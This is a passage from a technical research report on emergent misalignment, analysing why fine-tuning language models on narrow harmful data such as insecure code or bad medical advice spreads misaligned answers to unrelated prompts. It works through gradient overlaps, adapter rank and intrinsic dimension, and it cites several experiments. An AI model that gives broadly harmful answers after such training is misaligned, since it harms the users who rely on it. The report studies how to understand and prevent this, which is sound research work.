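2. Using that feature everywhere takes a smaller change than using it in only one context.
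3. Gradient descent tends to find the smaller change.
4. Low rank strengthens that tendency.

Only the last premise is about capacity. If the first three were true and the last false, fine-tuning would often spread a behavior, but full fine-tuning would spread it as far as a small adapter would.

### A feature that already lowers the loss

The misalignment direction seems to exist before a model learns to follow instructions. Drake and Eberstadt used it to tell misaligned responses from aligned ones in the base model's activations. Their classifier scored about 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four other training seeds gave scores of 0.84 to 0.93, and shuffling the labels reduced the score to chance.

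The premise also requires the feature to lower the training loss, and the evidence for that is weaker. Moving along the direction lowers the loss on insecure code, but most of that decrease also occurs on secure code. A model can recognize hostile text without that ability helping it write insecure code. In the 7B model, moving along the direction changed the loss on insecure code about as much as moving along a random one, although training on bad medical advice made the same model broadly misaligned. So a model can have the feature and still gain little from using it on a particular task.

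*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* tests the influence of earlier training more directly, using an artificial language. Each prompt is a sequence of symbols that stand for ideas. The domain determines which ideas appear and what can follow each one, and the task determines which ideas form the answer. Every task has two valid answers, such as the last idea in the sequence and the first. The researchers arbitrarily labeled one answer aligned and the other misaligned. They trained a small model from scratch on both kinds of answer, taught it to give the aligned answer everywhere, and then briefly fine-tuned it on misaligned answers to one task in one domain.

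One experiment varied the share of misaligned answers in the original training data from 32.5% to 100%. On the hardest task, misalignment in other domains rose from about 7% to 15%. As a share of the rate in the fine-tuned domain, it rose from 20% to 37%, so stronger in-domain learning can't explain the whole increase. On the easiest task, misalignment in other domains stayed between 15% and 18%. Earlier exposure to a behavior can therefore make it spread further, though not on every task. Because the artificial answers have no meaning, the experiment can't show whether a general feature for harmful behavior has the same effect.

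### The cost of keeping a feature in one context

The gate of a rank-one adapter gives a simple way to compare the sizes of broad and narrow changes. Suppose every prompt activates a shared direction c with strength 3, and medical prompts also activate a perpendicular direction m with strength 1. Both directions have length 1. The gate must respond with strength 1 to medical prompts. Three gates that do this are:

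| Gate | Length of the gate | Response to medical prompts | Response to other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33c | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3c + 0.1m | 0.32 | 1 | 0.9 |
| m | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second gate is the smallest possible, and it responds almost as strongly to other prompts as to medical ones. A gate that ignores other prompts must be about three times as long.

These numbers depend on how much the two kinds of prompt have in common. If the shared direction has strength p and the medical one strength q, the smallest gate responds to other prompts with strength p²/(p² + q²). With p = 1 and q = 3, this is only 0.1, so the smallest change is already quite narrow. This possibility is the best objection to the second premise as a general rule. For example, requests for programs differ from ordinary conversation in both content and format, so confining a change to them may take little extra movement.

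The main evidence from real models comes from Soligo and colleagues (2026). This report relies on two second-hand summaries of their finding, neither of which gives numbers. Kaczér and colleagues report that general misalignment takes a smaller update than narrow misalignment and is more stable. Drake and Eberstadt describe general misalignment as the solution with lower loss and greater stability. These descriptions are compatible, because a solution that reaches a given loss with a smaller update may also reach a lower loss with an update of fixed size.

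A comparison like this can't show how small a narrow solution can be. If one training method finds a narrow solution of length 3, another might find one of length 1.5. The comparison also used overt data, so it doesn't show which solution is smaller for insecure code.

The artificial language gives another reason to expect broad changes to be small. If a model uses the same computation for a task in every domain, changing that computation changes its answers in all of them. Limiting the change to one domain would also require a mechanism to detect that domain.

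In an experiment with six tasks and five domains, misalignment spread further across domains on tasks that the aligned model had learned well. Some of this came from stronger in-domain learning, since the trend was weaker when the researchers divided the spread by the in-domain rate. They suggest that well-learned tasks rely more on computations shared across domains than poorly learned tasks do. With only six tasks, other differences between them could have produced the same trend.

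Misalignment also followed the task more than the topic. After ten training steps on one task in one domain, the increases in misaligned answers were:

| Tested task | Increase across the five domains, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Find an idea that appears once or repeatedly (trained task) | 84 to 93 |
| Find the most or least frequent idea | 59 to 78 |
| Find the first or last idea | 28 to 39 |
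| Two tasks that select ideas by position | 11 to 21 |
| Find the majority or minority idea | About 0 |

One of the five domains had almost nothing in common with the trained one, yet misalignment on the trained task spread there too. The researchers think the tasks in the second and third rows gained the most because they also select ideas by position or count. But finding the majority idea also requires counting, and misalignment did not spread to that task, so this explanation is incomplete.

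They found the same pattern in ordinary language. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on harmful answers in 12 combinations of three topics and four tasks: giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing. Misalignment usually spread most when the test prompt had the same task as the training data, and changing the topic mattered less. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring.

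This supports the earlier suggestion that bad medical advice spreads further than insecure code partly because some of the eight standard questions also ask for advice. If so, the medical advice might spread further than the code at every rank, even if capacity had no effect.

### How one training step changes other answers

How far a small update spreads can be worked out from the gradients of the original model. Let f(x) be a score for the trained behavior on prompt x, such as the log-odds of a harmful answer over a harmless one. Let ∇f(x) be the gradient of this score with respect to the weights that training may change. A step of gradient descent on prompt x changes the weights by

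η·k·∇f(x)

where η is the learning rate and k is how strongly the loss pushes the score upward. For a small step, the score on a new prompt y changes by the product of this movement and the gradient at y:

change in f(y) ≈ η·k·∇f(y)·∇f(x)

The product ∇f(y)·∇f(x) is the gradient overlap between the two prompts. If x′ is a new prompt from the training domain and y is from another domain, then

out-of-domain change ÷ in-domain change ≈ [∇f(y)·∇f(x)] ÷ [∇f(x′)·∇f(x)]

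Both η and k cancel, so a higher learning rate makes both scores change faster without altering their ratio. If the gradients stay about the same during training, the changes from successive steps add up and the ratio holds for the whole run. With many training prompts, each score depends on a weighted sum of overlaps, so the ratio stays constant only if the prompts have similar ratios or keep similar weights.

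The choice of layers does matter. A gradient overlap is a sum over the trained weights, so each layer contributes its own part and freezing a layer removes that part. Here is an invented example:

| Trained layers | In-domain overlap | Out-of-domain overlap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Late | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Both | 20 | 11 | 0.55 |

Training both groups gives a ratio between those of the two groups, as long as their in-domain overlaps are positive.

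Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether real fine-tuning follows this approximation. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. On 12 tasks, a classifier built only from gradient overlaps was nearly as accurate as the fine-tuned model. On eight of these, the gradients also stayed similar and the linear approximation recovered at least half of the improvement from training.

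The approximation worked best when the task resembled the model's original training. If a model can already do a task fairly well, it needs only a small adjustment, which leaves its gradients mostly unchanged. That might apply to insecure code, since Qwen2.5-32B can already program, but 6,000 programs are a much larger training set than the ones Malladi's group used.

Adam requires a slightly different formula. Early in training it behaves much like a method that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so the overlap becomes ∇f(y)·sign(∇f(x)). The learning rate still cancels, and each layer still contributes separately. However, a high learning rate can break the linear approximation. On a task that involved sorting news articles by topic, gradient overlaps alone gave good accuracy, but training with Adam did not follow the approximation. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to the larger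 learning rate that gave the best fine-tuning results.

The overlap ratio in this derivation could explain the slopes that Mukherjee and colleagues measured. It would be c in the earlier toy model, where a larger c gives a steeper line. This would explain why the learning rate mostly moves models along one line, while the choice of layers changes the slope. It would also explain why training all of OLMo-3-7B gave a slope between the one from training only its first layers and the one from training only its last layers.

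However, this interpretation extends well beyond a single small training step. In-domain rates in those experiments reached 98%, and the gradients may have changed a lot during training. The slopes also depend on how widely prompts vary in their thresholds for the behavior, which gradient overlaps don't measure. A direct test would compute the overlaps for each three-layer chunk of the original model and check whether they predict the slopes after training.

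### Whether training finds the smallest change

The same approximation supports the third premise. Each step adds a multiple of a training gradient to the weights, so the total update is a combination of training gradients. Any other update that produces the same scores on the training prompts differs from it by a change perpendicular to all those gradients. Adding a perpendicular change makes the update larger, so gradient descent finds the smallest update that produces those scores.

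In the gate example, gradient descent would find 0.3c + 0.1m, which responds to other prompts with strength 0.9. This gate is narrower than the broadest possible one, but not fully narrow.

Stability could add to this preference. If the loss rises only slowly as the weights move away from a broad solution, noisy training steps are less likely to push the model out of it. This fits the two second-hand reports that general misalignment is more stable, but neither report explains how Soligo and colleagues measured stability.

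Malladi and colleagues also note that fine-tuning ends close to the starting weights when it follows the linear approximation. But the proof above applies only to gradient descent with fixed gradients. Adam's early steps are about the same size for every weight, regardless of the gradient's size, so the total update needn't be the shortest one. The gradients may also change during training, which would allow new features to form.

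The best empirical objection is that full fine-tuning on insecure code did not make Qwen2.5-32B broadly misaligned. If a broad solution took the smallest change and gradient descent reliably found it, the model should have become broadly misaligned, so at least one of those assumptions is wrong in this case.

Drake and Eberstadt's L2-SP penalty gives weak evidence for the first explanation, because penalizing large updates did not bring out a smaller, broad solution.

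### Whether capacity limits the update at all

The fourth premise is the capacity argument that Cundy and Drake and Eberstadt make about insecure code. But "capacity" can refer to several different limits, and an adapter may reach one without reaching the others. The table describes rank-one adapters on every matrix of Qwen2.5-32B:

| Quantity | What it affects | Rank-one adapters on every matrix |
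|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | How much information the update can store | About 8.4 million parameters |
| Rank | How many directions the update can use at each matrix | 1 at each of 448 matrices |
| Update size | How far training can move the weights | No fixed limit |
| Ease of optimization | Which solutions training reaches in the available steps | Depends on the starting values, optimizer and learning rate |

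Parameter count is unlikely to limit these adapters, since they have about 1,400 parameters for each of the 6,000 training examples. Research on intrinsic dimension suggests that fine-tuning can work with far fewer.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained models while allowing their weights to change only in a small random subspace:

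θ = θ₀ + Pφ

Here θ₀ is the original set of weights, φ is a list of d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random matrix that turns those numbers into changes to all the weights. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which training only φ reaches 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. For example, if full fine-tuning gets 85% of answers right, the model trained only through φ must get at least 76.5% right.

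They estimated it for two tasks, deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning and whether two questions do. The first had about 3,700 training examples and the second about 363,000. These estimates come from a version of the method that uses some of the trainable numbers to adjust how much each layer changes:

| Model | Same-meaning sentences | Same-meaning questions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
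| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-Base from scratch, measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks at intervals, and found that it fell as training continued. Larger existing models generally needed fewer trainable numbers than smaller ones. They conclude that pretraining teaches a model representations from which it can learn new tasks with a short description. This supports the general idea behind the first premise, but not the claim that a misalignment feature helps with insecure code.

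The rank-one adapters have about 40,000 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-Large needed for the first task. Even a single rank-one adapter on one MLP matrix of Qwen2.5-32B has 158 times as many. Writing programs is much harder than choosing between two labels, so the comparison doesn't prove that either setup has enough parameters to learn insecure code narrowly. The 90% standard is also lenient, because a model that guesses between two labels already gets about half right. If full accuracy is 85%, the standard requires only 76.5%, which is about three-quarters of the improvement from 50% to 85%.

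Intrinsic dimension also has a connection to generalization, but one that is easy to confuse with breadth. For models trained in a d-dimensional subspace on m examples, Aghajanyan and colleagues prove a bound of the form

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + constant × √(d/m)

The bound applies only to new examples from the same distribution as the training data, so it doesn't cover whether bad medical advice spreads to questions about home repairs. It is also uninformative at the scale of rank-one adapters, because with 8.4 million parameters and 6,000 examples the square root is about 37, while an error rate can't exceed 1.

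The trend with model size is hard to reconcile with a shortage of parameters. If larger models need fewer trainable parameters, a rank-one adapter should restrict a 7B model more than a 32B model, especially since the adapter is also smaller in the 7B model. Yet Drake and Eberstadt found high misalignment at low rank only in the 32B model. The first premise requires a feature that lowers the loss on insecure code, and the smaller models may lack one. In that case, their results don't test the fourth premise.

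### Rank and the start of training

Low rank could make some narrow solutions harder to learn, because the update to each matrix can change its output in only a few directions, which all the training examples must share. But the gradient-overlap calculation gives no reason to expect this near the start of training.

An adapter at first follows the ordinary gradient projected through the random matrix A. Malladi and colleagues use the standard result that random projections roughly preserve the dot products between vectors when they keep enough dimensions. An adapter of sufficient rank should therefore have nearly the same gradient overlaps as full fine-tuning, apart from a constant factor that cancels in the ratio. In their experiments, adapters and full fine-tuning also performed similarly on several tasks.

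A rough calculation shows how much rank matters here. If two input vectors of length 1 have a dot product of 0.5, a correctly scaled random projection to r dimensions gives an estimate of that dot product with a standard deviation of √(1.25/r). For a rank-one adapter on a single matrix, the standard deviation is about 1.1, so the estimate is almost useless. Averaging over 448 independent matrices that contribute equally reduces the standard deviation to about 0.05, and raising the rank to 32 on every matrix reduces it further, to below 0.01.

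A single low-rank adapter may therefore start with overlaps quite different from those in full fine-tuning, but its errors are random and don't favor broad solutions. With adapters on every matrix, rank should hardly affect the initial ratio. This agrees with the small differences in slope that Mukherjee and colleagues found across ranks for bad medical advice, but it doesn't predict the large fall in misalignment across the ranks Drake and Eberstadt tested.

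The result about random projections applies only to gradient descent, and only when full fine-tuning itself follows the linear approximation. Adam uses the signs of the gradients, and a random projection doesn't preserve overlaps between signs. Most experiments on emergent misalignment also train for hundreds of steps, by which time the adapter no longer has its starting values.

### How training a product could favor strong features

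Later in training, an adapter can favor strong features because it trains a product of two matrices. Consider one weight w that training pushes upward with a constant force g. In full fine-tuning by gradient descent, after time t it has grown to

w = g·t

Now replace the weight with a product b·a, where b starts at 0 and a starts at 1. Each factor grows in proportion to the other, which gives

w = ½ sinh(2gt)

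The function sinh(z) is close to z when z is small but grows exponentially when z is large. Suppose the loss pushes a shared feature with force 3 and a context-specific feature with force 1:

| Time | Shared ÷ specific, full fine-tuning | Shared ÷ specific, product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 8.5 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 56 |

If the misalignment direction lowers the loss faster than any feature specific to insecure code, training a product of two factors increases that direction's lead. This effect doesn't require low rank, because each feature in the calculation has its own pair of factors. It would therefore explain a difference between adapters and full fine-tuning more easily than a difference between ranks. The difference between adapters and full fine-tuning is also better supported.

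Real training would weaken the effect because the force on each feature falls as the loss falls, and because Adam makes the early steps about the same size whether the force is strong or weak. The calculation gives a possible reason for adapters to favor existing features, but it doesn't estimate how much they do so.

Even if a low-rank adapter favors the strongest feature, extra capacity doesn't remove that feature's advantage. A higher-rank update can add features specific to insecure code, which leaves less loss for the shared feature to reduce, but the ordinary training loss doesn't penalize using the shared feature too. Broad misalignment would therefore decline gradually as capacity increases, but not necessarily disappear. Greater capacity alone also doesn't explain why full fine-tuning moved the instruct model against the misalignment direction.

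Measuring intrinsic dimension could test the capacity argument more directly. Researchers could train Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code in random subspaces of increasing dimension, once with the ordinary loss and once with an added KL penalty on unrelated prompts to keep the behavior narrow. They would then find the smallest dimension at which each version reaches the same in-domain rate of insecure code. If the narrow solution needs many more dimensions, limited capacity could rule it out while still allowing the broad one. If both need about the same number, any effect of adapter rank must come from how training proceeds.
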